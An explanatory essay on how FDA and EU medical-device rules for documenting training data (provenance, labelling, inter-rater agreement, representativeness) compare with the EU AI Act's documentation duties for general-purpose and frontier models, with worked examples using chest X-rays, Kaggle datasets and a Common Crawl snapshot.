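# What medical device rules on training data can teach the documentation of frontier AI models

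## The rules that apply to medical AI and to general-purpose models

Training data are the examples a machine-learning model learns from. A model that detects tumours may learn from several thousand scans, each labelled with a radiologist's finding, while the training data for a conversational model include a large part of the public web. The data strongly affect what a model can do and for whom it fails. Documenting them means recording where the examples came from, whom they describe, what the developer did to them and which ones it held back for testing.

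Makers of medical AI write such records because regulators ask for them before a product goes on sale. General-purpose models, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls foundation models, can do many different tasks and go into many products. Their developers came under a comparable but less demanding duty in the European Union only in August 2025. This duty matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Whether medical practice could supplement the EU rules depends first on what each set of rules covers. Device law applies to products with a medical purpose, while the law on general-purpose models applies to the model itself.

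### Intended use and the American routes to market

The FDA has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The software may be part of a machine, such as a scanner, or run on its own on a hospital computer. An AI-enabled device is a medical device in which at least one function relies on an AI model. The FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), uses "model" only for the mathematical construct that turns new input into a prediction, and "AI-enabled device" for the whole product that contains it.

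Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, meaning the medical purpose, users and patients for which its maker puts it on the market. For example, a program might look for signs of stroke in adults' head scans and move suspicious cases to the top of a radiologist's list. Because the purpose, user and patients are fixed, a reviewer can ask whether the training scans included people over eighty and came from more than one make of scanner. Without an intended use, nobody could say what the right mix of scans would have been.

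Intended use also limits the FDA's authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 narrowed the definition of a device to exclude software for hospital administration, general wellness, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excluded some decision-support software, provided, among other conditions, that a health professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The same model can therefore fall inside or outside device law depending on what its seller offers it for.

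For a product that is a device, the level of risk largely decides the route to market. US law sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and most AI-enabled devices so far have been Class II. There are three main routes:

- **510(k) notification.** The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. The older device need not contain any AI. Under the FDA draft, an AI-enabled device can be equivalent to a conventional one with the same intended use if, among other conditions, it does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Most 510(k) applicants do not need a new clinical trial.
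- **De Novo classification.** This is the route for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predecessor to compare it with. Once the FDA grants the request, later makers can use that device as their own point of comparison.
- **Premarket approval.** The maker of a Class III device has to supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

Nearly all AI-enabled devices have taken the first route. In *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's public list, of which 1,553 had come through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them and cardiovascular medicine, the second-largest category, for 154. The software firm IntuitionLabs dates this version of the list to 4 September 2026 and its latest decision to 29 June. The true number of devices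 is probably higher. The trade news site MedTech Dive notes that the FDA compiles the list from product codes and device summaries and does not present it as exhaustive, so a device can be missing because its public summary does not mention AI.

Because 510(k) is the dominant review route, records of training and test data usually help a reviewer judge whether a new device does an established job about as well as an older one. A general-purpose model has no established job in this sense, so there is no obvious device to compare it with.

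The FDA has also had few chances to apply its methods to such models. Mesko reports that, as of September 2026, it had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model. The closest it had come was in March 2026, when it gave breakthrough designation to a generative application for patients from the company RecovryAI. That status brings closer contact with reviewers but no permission to sell. The FDA's experience of reviewing data records therefore comes mostly from models that do one or a few narrow tasks.

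Even that experience could shrink. The Congressional Research Service mentions that several types of AI radiology device had been under consideration for exemption from the 510(k) requirement. Radiology devices make up about three quarters of the list, so a broad exemption would remove the main occasion on which makers show the agency these records.

### What the FDA requires and what it only recommends

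Every device maker must register with the FDA, report harmful events and run a quality management system, which consists of the written procedures and records it uses to control design, suppliers, changes and complaints. A maker that changes a device after authorisation must generally submit a further application, unless the change falls under a predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes that the FDA authorises along with the device.

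The detailed advice on what to write about training data has a weaker legal standing. Most of it is in the draft guidance that the FDA issued on 7 January 2025, which has chapters on data management, validation, monitoring and the public summary of an application. The guidance "is not binding on FDA or the public", and a maker may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. The FDA defines "should" in the guidance as "suggested or recommended, but not required". It is therefore a mistake to quote the document as a list of legal requirements, except where it cites a specific statute or regulation.

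Because the guidance is still a draft, it carries even less weight. Each page is marked "Not for Implementation", and the text will represent the FDA's current thinking only once it is final. In its work plan, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the agency's device centre put the final version on the B-list, which holds documents it will publish if resources permit. On 1 October 2026 the agency gave it a higher priority. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the final version is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. No final version had appeared by early December 2026.

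In practice, the FDA's recommendations are closer to obligations than their wording suggests. A maker on any of the three routes cannot sell its device until the FDA has decided. The agency based its recommendations on its experience of reviewing AI-enabled devices, so a maker that leaves out the recommended account of its data can expect reviewers to ask for it, and has to persuade them that its own approach meets the law. The recommendations have force because the maker needs the FDA's decision, and they would have much less for a developer who can release a model without anyone's permission.

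### Devices in the European Union

The EU regulates these products under two 2017 laws. The Medical Device Regulation covers devices in general, including software with a medical purpose. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers tests on human samples, such as blood or tissue, and the software that interprets them. Whether either law applies depends on the purpose the maker states, much as it does under US law.

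In the EU, a notified body assesses most products above the lowest risk class before they are sold. Notified bodies are private organisations designated by EU states, and no EU agency has the FDA's role. The notified body examines the maker's quality management system and the technical documentation, a non-public file on the product, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. Makers of some low-risk devices certify their own products.

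Neither device regulation mentions training data by name, but the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, does. The Act places its heaviest product duties on "high-risk" AI systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical product falls into this group if the AI system is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and that product must be assessed by a third party. Annex I lists both device regulations, and most AI-enabled devices already need third-party assessment by a notified body, so most are automatically high-risk.

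High-risk status brings duties on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. Article 10, the most relevant here, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the system's intended purpose. The EU has thus made much of what the FDA recommends legally binding.

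The EU has not yet applied the AI Act to medical devices. The rules for AI in regulated products were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, which moved the date to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments were in force by 29 July, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick. The EU delayed the rules because the technical standards, guidance and assessment bodies they depend on were not ready.

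The Omnibus also made two substantive changes that affect data records. One concerns sensitive personal data. A maker can hardly check whether a model works equally well for different ethnic groups without data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends that permission to other AI systems and models, but creates no duty to look for bias. According to Orrick, the processing must be strictly necessary, and the developer must consider synthetic or non-sensitive data first, restrict access, limit onward sharing and delete the data in good time.

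The other change narrows the definition of "safety component". AI that only adds convenience or improves efficiency no longer makes a product high-risk, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This helps the maker of a scanner with an AI scheduling feature but does little for the maker of diagnostic software, because the diagnostic AI system is itself the medical product and meets the first condition directly.

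### One regime or two

From August 2028, the maker of an AI-enabled device will have to satisfy both a device regulation and the AI Act. MedTech Europe (the industry's European association), its German counterpart BVMed and others tried to prevent this by asking for a single route under which the device regulations alone would contain the AI requirements. The Parliament took up the idea during the Omnibus negotiations and proposed moving the two device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I.

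The change of section has large effects because the high-risk duties apply directly to products under a Section A law, but almost none of them apply directly to products under a Section B law. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes further rules under the sector's own law. Until it has written those rules, the maker has to follow only the sector's law.

The final compromise rejected the move for medical devices, Taylor Wessing reports, although the Omnibus did grant it to machinery. Device makers got a weaker remedy, under which the Commission may limit the AI Act's application where a sector's law already contains equivalent AI-specific requirements. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt a legal act clarifying how this will work. The duties begin the same day, so makers cannot safely plan on any relief. The Commission must also ask the European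 standards bodies for unified standards that cover both regimes, and smaller firms may use simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

The dispute continues over a separate proposal, COM(2025) 1023, which the Commission made in December 2025 to revise the two device regulations. It would make those regulations the main framework for medical AI, leave the AI Act a limited role, and have notified bodies check AI-specific requirements within the ordinary device assessment. The Omnibus did not enact this proposal, which was still pending when Taylor Wessing described it shortly after negotiators settled the Omnibus in May 2026. The dual regime will remain in place unless the Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

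Industry objects that the AI Act duplicates existing work. Device makers already keep a quality management system, a risk file and technical documentation for their notified bodies, and a second law with its own vocabulary can add work without producing new information about the product. This is a fair complaint about risk management or incident reporting, where the two regimes largely overlap. It is weaker for training data, because the device regulations have no counterpart to Article 10 of the AI Act. Removing the direct duty to comply with that article would therefore remove a requirement unless legislators wrote a replacement.

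For patients, the effect therefore depends mainly on timing. They would lose little if equivalent rules on data were in place under the device regulations on the day the direct duties ended. If those rules came years later, a maker's obligation to show that its data represent patients would depend in the meantime on general clauses about safety and clinical evidence. Under the dual regime, notified bodies need the competence to assess data governance against the AI Act. They would need much the same competence under the proposed regime, but would apply it through a law they already know. They need settled standards under either regime, and the lack of those standards was a main reason for the delay to 2028.

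Makers can reduce the duplication themselves. The AI Act allows a single set of technical documentation for a product covered by both laws, and Taylor Wessing advises firms to build the AI requirements into their existing quality system.

### Duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act treats general-purpose models in a chapter of their own, and the duties there fall on the developer whatever anyone later uses the model for. Under Article 53, the developer of a model on the EU market must do four things:

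- draw up technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and on what data, and hand it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, or to national authorities;
- give downstream developers, the firms that build products on the model, the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
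- publish a training-content summary, a public account of the data used for training.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when the total computation used for training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers of models above this threshold must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The threshold is the closest EU law comes to defining a frontier model, though it measures computation rather than ability.

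These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The rules for general-purpose models lack two features of device law. First, nobody has to read the technical documentation before the model goes on sale; the developer keeps the file and produces it if an authority asks. Second, the developer's duties are not tied to an intended use. Article 10 can require representative data because a device has a stated purpose and stated patients to represent, whereas Article 53 requires the developer to describe its data but sets no standard for what the data should be like.

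The two sets of rules overlap when someone builds a medical product on a general-purpose model. The product then needs an intended use and a route to market, like any other device. In the United States, the FDA can ask about the model only in this case, because its authority covers only devices. In the EU, the Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems built by the same firm, or corporate group, as the underlying model. But the European Parliament summary says that national authorities should keep responsibility in certain cases, particularly where a sector has its own supervision. A frontier developer that sold its own diagnostic software would therefore probably deal with the device authorities about the software and with the AI Office about the model.

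| Who | What they must show | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device maker, US, 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a device already on sale | FDA | Before sale; in force |
| Device maker, US, De Novo | That a novel device of low or moderate risk is reasonably safe and effective | FDA | Before sale; in force |
| Device maker, US, premarket approval | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | FDA | Before sale; in force |
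| Device maker, EU device regulations | Technical documentation and a working quality management system | Notified body, except for self-certified devices | Before sale; in force |
| Maker of a high-risk device, EU AI Act | Data governance, risk management and the other high-risk duties | Notified body | Before sale; from 2 August 2028 |
| Developer of a general-purpose model, EU AI Act | Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | On request; duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
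| The same developer | Information on the model's abilities and limits | Downstream developers | Same dates |
| The same developer | Training-content summary | The public | Same dates |

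## Recording where data and labels came from

A device maker's account of its data starts with provenance: where the data came from, who collected them, when, on what terms, and what has happened to them since. The FDA asks for this in Section VIII of its 2025 draft guidance because, in an AI-enabled device, "the model is part of the mechanism of action", a term more often used for how a drug works in the body. Reviewers who know nothing about the training examples therefore have only a partial account of how the device works.

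In one of the agency's examples, which uses photographs of skin, the pictures of melanomas include a ruler and the pictures of harmless moles do not. A model trained on them can learn to recognise rulers instead of melanomas, and it will still score well on test photographs from the same clinics. A record of who took the photographs, and how, could help a reviewer spot this problem, which would not show up in the accuracy figure.

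Suppose a firm has 40,000 chest X-rays from four hospitals and wants to sell software that flags possible pneumonia in adults.

### Collection, cleaning and storage

The firm would name the four hospitals and refer to each the same way throughout its submission, so that a reviewer can follow Hospital C from the description of the data to the test results. It would give the period over which the hospitals took the images, because a set that runs through 2020 will contain many cases of Covid-19. It would say which patients and images it included and which it excluded. If it excluded every image from a portable bedside machine, the model was trained on few images of the sickest patients, who cannot get to the X-ray room.

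The hospitals took these images during ordinary care rather than for a study, so they count as real-world data. The FDA recommends assessing whether such data are fit for purpose, considering both relevance and reliability. An archive with many cases of adult pneumonia could be relevant but still unreliable if the only diagnosis for each film was a billing code that a clerk entered before the test results came back. A firm that uses an existing database should also explain why that database is appropriate.

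The other collection items include the size of each dataset, its limitations, the controls against human error and the firm's efforts to enrol a varied group of patients. For synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real patient data, the firm needs to explain how it made them and why they suit the purpose.

Cleaning means removing incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records. The firm describes its rules for doing this, how it handles missing values, and whether each step takes place inside or outside the device. The location matters because if staff cropped the training images by hand and the finished product receives uncropped ones, the model will be used on images that differ from those it was trained on. The FDA is stricter about test data, which a firm should process only in ways that match what the model will receive in practice. A firm can defend removing blurred films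 from the training set, but removing them from the test set makes the device look better than it is, unless the device itself rejects blurred films.

The storage item covers security and version control. Suppose Hospital B discovers that it filed 300 films under the wrong patients, and the firm corrects the records. Models trained before and after the correction learned from different data, and without version numbers nobody can later tell which data each model was trained on.

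This is a lot to record. In the FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox*, device lawyers remarked on the level of detail the agency expects about data management. With four hospitals, though, the work is laborious but manageable, because each hospital has staff who know how the images were produced, and the firm can call them.

### Labels and the reference standard

A model that learns from labelled examples also learns the labellers' mistakes, so the FDA asks how the firm determined the labels. It calls the best available measure of the true answer for each case the reference standard. For pneumonia, the firm could use the report that the hospital's radiologist wrote at the time, pay a panel to read the films again, or use CT scans from the same day, which show the lungs far better but exist only for patients whose doctors ordered one. Each choice produces a somewhat different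 set of cases counted as pneumonia. The firm should describe how it established the standard, how uncertain the standard is, and what it did with films for which the answer was missing or unclear.

When clinicians supply the standard, the FDA also wants the grading protocol, the number of clinicians and their qualifications, the information they had in front of them, and the procedure for settling disagreements. The information clinicians had matters because a radiologist who has read "fever and cough for five days" in the notes may find pneumonia on more films than one who sees the film alone. The FDA also recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions. A second reader who can see the first reader's answer is likely to go along with it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the label is correct. The firm should also document the annotators' training and instructions,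 and its plan for dealing with labels that turn out to be wrong.

Where clinicians set the standard, the agency also asks how much they vary, both from one another and, where applicable, between two readings by the same person. A common measure of this is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It corrects the raw agreement between two readers for the agreement they would reach by chance. Suppose two radiologists independently read the same 1,000 films:

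| | Reader B: pneumonia | Reader B: no pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: pneumonia | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Reader A: no pneumonia | 60 | 820 | 880 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

They agree on 80 + 820 = 900 films, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Some of that is luck. Reader A finds pneumonia on 12% of films and Reader B on 14%. If their decisions had nothing to do with each other, they would both say "pneumonia" on 0.12 × 0.14 = 0.0168 of the films and both say "no pneumonia" on 0.88 × 0.86 = 0.7568 of them. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement of 0.7736. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the readers actually achieved:

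κ = (0.90 − 0.7736) / (1 − 0.7736) = 0.1264 / 0.2264 ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a widely used rule of thumb, 0.56 is "moderate", which sounds much worse than "90% agreement". The descriptions differ because, as the table shows, at least one reader saw pneumonia on 180 films, but both readers saw it on only 80 of those.

Kappa also depends on how common the condition is. If each reader had found pneumonia on half the films, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. A firm should therefore report the whole table along with kappa. The FDA sets no threshold in the draft and asks only whether the variability is within commonly accepted standards for the task.

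Even a high kappa does not make the labels true, since two radiologists with the same training can miss the same faint shadow. Cabitza (2026) says developers assume that correct and objective labels are available, and puts this first among the flaws of medical machine learning. The FDA's item on the uncertainty of the reference standard partly addresses the problem by showing reviewers how large the error in the labels may be, though it does not remove the error.

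### What Article 10(2) adds

EU law will require much of the same information from August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply to medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text from July 2026, lists eight points that a maker's data governance must cover. Point (b) concerns where the data came from and how the maker collected them, and point (c) concerns preparation, including annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation. Recital 67, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, expressly extends the quality requirements to labels.

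The EU goes beyond the FDA's list in two respects. For personal data, a maker's practices must cover why the data was originally collected. Recital 67 connects this with data protection law, which restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes. The four hospitals took their X-rays to treat patients, so the firm needs a legal basis for using them to train a commercial product.

Point (d) concerns assumptions about what the data measure. The firm might have assumed that "consolidation" in a radiologist's report means pneumonia, when the word can also describe bleeding or a tumour. Once the firm writes this assumption down, a notified body can challenge it.

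The FDA is much more specific about labels. Article 10(2) mentions annotation and labelling but not blinding, the number of annotators or how well they agreed. A maker that has worked through the FDA's list will have most of what Article 10(2)(b) and (c) require. Without that list, it could meet the wording of Article 10 with an account that gives little detail, at least until the technical standards are published.

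### The maker's file, and a case without one

A maker would normally keep these records in its quality management system, organised by source. For each hospital in the example, the file would hold the agreement on how the firm may use the images, the ethics committee's decision, the consent form or waiver of consent, and a note of how the hospital removed patients' identities. Section VIII does not include consent among its data items, but it does include a referral by the FDA to its separate rules on informed consent and ethics review. For a dataset that the firm buys or downloads, a licence replaces the agreement, and it may forbid commercial use even if anyone can download the files.

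*Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a Google-owned site where users share data. It assessed them against nine items on provenance from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models. Both datasets scored zero out of nine, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson works. Nobody had recorded when, where, why or how the data were gathered, or whether they described real patients.

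Researchers used the two datasets anyway. Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that built prediction models on them. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that developers had turned another 11 into computer or phone tools, and that two stroke risk calculators were still online.

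Simple checks would have shown that the datasets contained thousands of duplicate patient records and very few missing values, which is unlikely in real hospital data. Some papers named a source, but according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026), they contradicted one another, citing clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization, or health records from the consultancy McKinsey. When Gibson and his supervisor Adrian Barnett questioned one paper, an author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. The journal later retracted the paper because its authors could not account for the data. QUT said journals had retracted seven papers by July 2026.

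Then 86 review articles cited models built from the two datasets, which made the models look more respectable. Kaggle data are common in this field. In the systematic review *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, ten of the included articles used them and only three used electronic health records. Barnett told Retraction Watch that citing such models in reviews is a kind of laundering, because few readers of a review go back to look at the data. Kaggle responded that it relies on users to report provenance and does not intend such datasets as evidence for medical decisions.

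Gibson and colleagues studied published research rather than authorised devices, and a patent does not give permission to sell a device. Even so, the most routine items the FDA asks for would have been enough to stop these models. A maker submitting one would have had to leave the clinical sites and dates blank, and a reviewer could have returned the application before looking at any accuracy figure.

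### The same record for a web crawl

Common Crawl is a non-profit foundation that archives web pages and lets anyone download them. Developers of language models have used its archives for years. The foundation publishes a new snapshot most months, and the one for August 2026 is labelled CC-MAIN-2026-34. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that this snapshot contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts and 33.1 million registered domains.

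The table below shows the same record filled in for both datasets. The X-ray entries are invented. The crawl entries assume a developer filters the snapshot and then trains a model on it.

| Field | 40,000 chest X-rays | August 2026 snapshot | Result for the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Four named hospitals | 33.1 million domains, all in an index | Complete, from automatic metadata |
| Dates | January 2019 to June 2024 | Fetched 7 to 20 August 2026; date of writing often unknown | Complete for fetching only |
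| Size | 40,000 images of 31,000 patients | 2.14 billion pages; number of authors unknown | Complete for pages only |
| Selection | Adults; no portable films | The crawler's rules, then the developer's filters | Complete as rules; their effects need sampling |
| Contents | Age, sex and diagnosis, from hospital records | Language, topic and quality, from software | Estimates that need checking on a sample |
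| Cleaning | 1,200 duplicates out; 300 misfiled films corrected | Filter code, settings and number of pages removed | Complete if the developer logs it |
| Original purpose | Treating patients | Different from page to page, seldom stated | Impossible |
| Permission | Agreement and ethics decision for each hospital | Some refusals, no agreements | Impossible, except for refusals |
| Reference standard | Two radiologists, κ = 0.56; a third settles disagreements | None | Does not apply |
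| Version | Version 4 | CC-MAIN-2026-34, with a checksum for each page | Complete |

Several fields can still be filled in because the crawler records them automatically. Common Crawl's *URL Index* has 30 columns of information on each page, including its address, when it was fetched, its file type and a checksum, which is a short code computed from the contents. Exact duplicates have identical checksums, so a developer can use the index to find the kind of fault that went unnoticed in the Kaggle data. Scanning a whole month's index cost at most about $1.50 as of September 2025. The index also marks pages that the crawler cut short, which is the sort of dataset limitation the FDA wants on record. The crawler has cut pages off at 5 MiB since March 2025, and did so at 1 MiB before that.

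Other columns contain predictions, though they look like facts. A program named CLD2 predicts each page's language, as Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* explains. Common Crawl has also added quality and topic ratings from IBM's GneissWeb project, which a developer can use to pick out medical pages, for instance. These predictions are labels, so the FDA's questions about labels apply to them. To find out how often CLD2 is right about Yoruba, a developer would ask several Yoruba speakers to judge a sample of pages independently, measure their agreement and compare their judgments with the program's output. Common Crawl has helped build a public test of this kind, CommonLID, which covers 109 languages. Developers can thus apply reference standards, blinding and kappa to the tools that sort the pages, even though nobody could apply them to the pages one by one.

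Reading every page of the August snapshot at ten seconds each would take about 5.9 million hours, or a year's work for some 3,000 people. Reading a random sample takes far less time and answers many questions well. With 10,000 pages, a developer can estimate the share of all pages that consist of advertising, or the share that contain personal data, to within about one percentage point.

Sampling can easily miss rare material. If reviewers find no medical records among 10,000 random pages, they can be 95% confident that their true share is below about 3 in 10,000. A snapshot of this size could still contain up to roughly 640,000 such pages. For anything rare and harmful, the developer has to search the whole set with software and then estimate how much the software misses.

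Sampling cannot recover the original purpose of each page or its author's permission. The firm with the X-rays needed four agreements, while the crawl would need millions, many with people nobody can trace. The available records cover only refusals. The snapshot includes the robots.txt files in which sites list what crawlers should avoid, and Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received. However, publishers may not accept the foundation's account of its practices. *The Atlantic* published an article accusing the foundation of lying to them, which it denies. A developer that copies these terms into its own file should note the dispute.

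The reference standard field is empty because it does not apply, not because information was lost. During this stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word, and the text itself supplies the answer. A good record would distinguish "does not apply" from "unknown" instead of leaving both blank.

A developer rarely trains on web crawls alone. It may also license a news archive, buy a collection of books or commission material from experts. These sources are few and come with signed agreements, so the developer could document them as fully as the firm documents its hospitals. Web crawls are too large for such detailed records, but that is little reason to exempt the rest of the training set.

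### Preference labels and model-written data

After training a model on web text, developers commonly pay people to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The model then learns to produce answers like the ones people picked. These preference labels are much closer to the hospital case than a web crawl is, because the developer commissions them. The developer can record who the raters were, what instructions they had, whether they worked independently and how often they agreed. If a contractor hires the raters, the developer can require the same records in the contract.

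The difficulty is the reference standard. Two radiologists who disagree about a film cannot both be right, but two raters who disagree about whether a blunt answer is better than a gentle one may both be reporting their preferences accurately. Suppose two raters choose the same answer in 75% of pairs, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. In radiology, a kappa of 0.50 could result from careless reading or unclear instructions. Here it could also mean that people want different things, and that information would be lost if a third rater's vote settled each disagreement. The developer should therefore keep the individual votes. It should also separate questions of taste from prompts with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, for which the FDA's list works almost unchanged.

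Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. The FDA's item on synthetic data fits this practice fairly well. Developers can easily document how the data arose, since software can log the model, version, prompt and settings behind every example. To show why the data are fit for purpose, they need an argument and preferably a test. The agency also assumes in its definition that synthetic data contain no real information about individuals. A language model can repeat passages from its own training data, so its developer has to check for this.

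The provenance of such text also includes the data the generating model learned from, which the developer may be unable to trace if another firm trained that model. In Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act, EU legislators singled out the risk of bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and training on model-written text is a clear instance. Web crawls also contain model-written pages, usually unlabeled, and a developer can only roughly estimate their share.

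### Formats, standards and audits

Researchers have proposed standard forms for describing datasets since at least 2018, when Bender and Friedman introduced data statements. Gebru and colleagues followed with datasheets in 2021, and Pushkarna and colleagues with data cards in 2022. As *Croissant* (2024) points out, these are mainly documents for people to read. In a datasheet, for example, a dataset's creator answers a list of questions in prose about why and how they made it. Prose answers are practical for data from four hospitals, but a developer with thousands of sources needs descriptions that software can read, which the Croissant format tries to provide.

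MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind Croissant, has since released version 1.1. Its metadata can link a dataset, a file or a single record to its source, to each processing step and to the person or program responsible. It can also include consent terms, such as "General Research Use" or "Non-Commercial Use", in a form that lets a program check whether a planned use is allowed. MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata and says Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1.

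Kaggle also embeds Croissant metadata, and relies on what its users choose to report. A Croissant file can be valid and still name a hospital that never supplied any data. The format makes records easier to search and compare, and missing entries easier to find, but someone still has to check that the entries are accurate.

Audits suggest that many entries would fail such a check. The Data Provenance Initiative's audit found problems with licences and attribution across widely used collections of training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) summarises the problem as ambiguous or missing metadata that undermined both legal compliance and reproducibility. A developer that copies the licence field from a download page may therefore be copying an error. It is safer to get the terms from whoever first released the data and keep a dated copy, as device makers need to do anyway.

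Standards bodies are now working on the same problem, so far without a finished result:

- OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a public review, which ran until 12 June, of a common schema for the origin, movement and quality of data.
- The international standard ISO/IEC 5181 on data provenance had reached its final draft by July, according to DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).
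- The US standards agency NIST published draft templates for public documentation of AI datasets and models in July and took comments until 16 September. It plans to hand the final draft to a standards organisation as a proposal for a voluntary standard, ANSI (2026) reports.

None of these would oblige a developer to do anything, though a regulator or a large customer could choose to demand one of them.

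Some researchers want the record to accompany the model. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) builds on the parts lists that software firms already keep. Its inventory of an AI system includes structured fields for the history of the training, validation and test data, but leaves out the data themselves, which are often too sensitive to share. According to the paper, this is especially relevant to foundation models, whose data may come from many upstream sources, some less trustworthy than others. A hospital network choosing between two models could compare their inventories without seeing any patient records.

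*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* goes further, with a method for proving cryptographically which batches of data a developer used in the later stages of training. Such a proof would prevent a developer from documenting one dataset and secretly training on another. It would not have helped with the Kaggle stroke data, because the researchers did train on the dataset they named, and the problem was that nobody knew where that dataset had come from.

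## Showing that data match the people and uses a model is for

Even if the firm with 40,000 chest X-rays could correctly trace every film to its hospital, its software might often miss pneumonia in patients over 85 if few of the films came from that age group. Regulators therefore also ask about representativeness, which is how closely a dataset matches the people and conditions the model will be used for.

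### What the FDA asks about patients and sites

The FDA draft asks the maker to explain how its data represent the intended-use population. The explanation should cover:

- the disease, including the numbers of positive and negative cases, severity, subtypes and the patients' other illnesses;
- the patients' sex, age, race, ethnicity, height and weight;
- the equipment and conditions, such as the type of scanner, the imaging settings and whether the patient was in intensive care;
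- the sites where the maker collected its test data.

The disease item matters because, if every ill patient in the test set has pneumonia across half a lung, the software may find nearly all of them and still miss most early cases. The FDA also wants to see how the data are distributed along each important characteristic, because "adults aged 18 to 95" could describe a dataset with only two patients over 85.

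Data from a single site are generally not enough. The draft suggests that "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites" may be appropriate for validating a device. This is an example, not a minimum, and it applies to test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. The FDA also recommends a mix of settings. Data from three university hospitals in three states would be geographically diverse but would reveal little about patients at a small community hospital.

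If a characteristic is missing from the records, the maker explains why and justifies using the data without it. If the maker validates the device on foreign data, it compares the foreign patients and medical practice with those in the United States. For example, if doctors in a country order X-rays only for severe symptoms, the X-rays will show sicker people. The FDA warns that AI-enabled devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices, because models can pick up quirks of their training data.

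The maker then reports results by subgroup, including by site and type of equipment. Poor results in one group can narrow the intended use the FDA will accept. According to the draft, disclosing a significant risk to a subpopulation may not be an adequate control.

### Article 10(3) to (5) of the AI Act

Article 10(3) of the AI Act, which will bind most device makers from August 2028, requires "sufficiently representative" data. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups on whom the maker intends the system to be used. A maker can combine several datasets to meet this standard, so the X-ray firm could fill its gap with films from geriatric wards. Article 10(4) also requires the data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose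 requires.

The Act does not specify how much is "sufficient". According to *Recital 122*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a maker that trained and tested its system on data reflecting the intended setting should be presumed to comply with the relevant part of the data-governance rules. A firm with data only from German hospitals would have a much weaker claim to that presumption if it also sold the software in Portugal.

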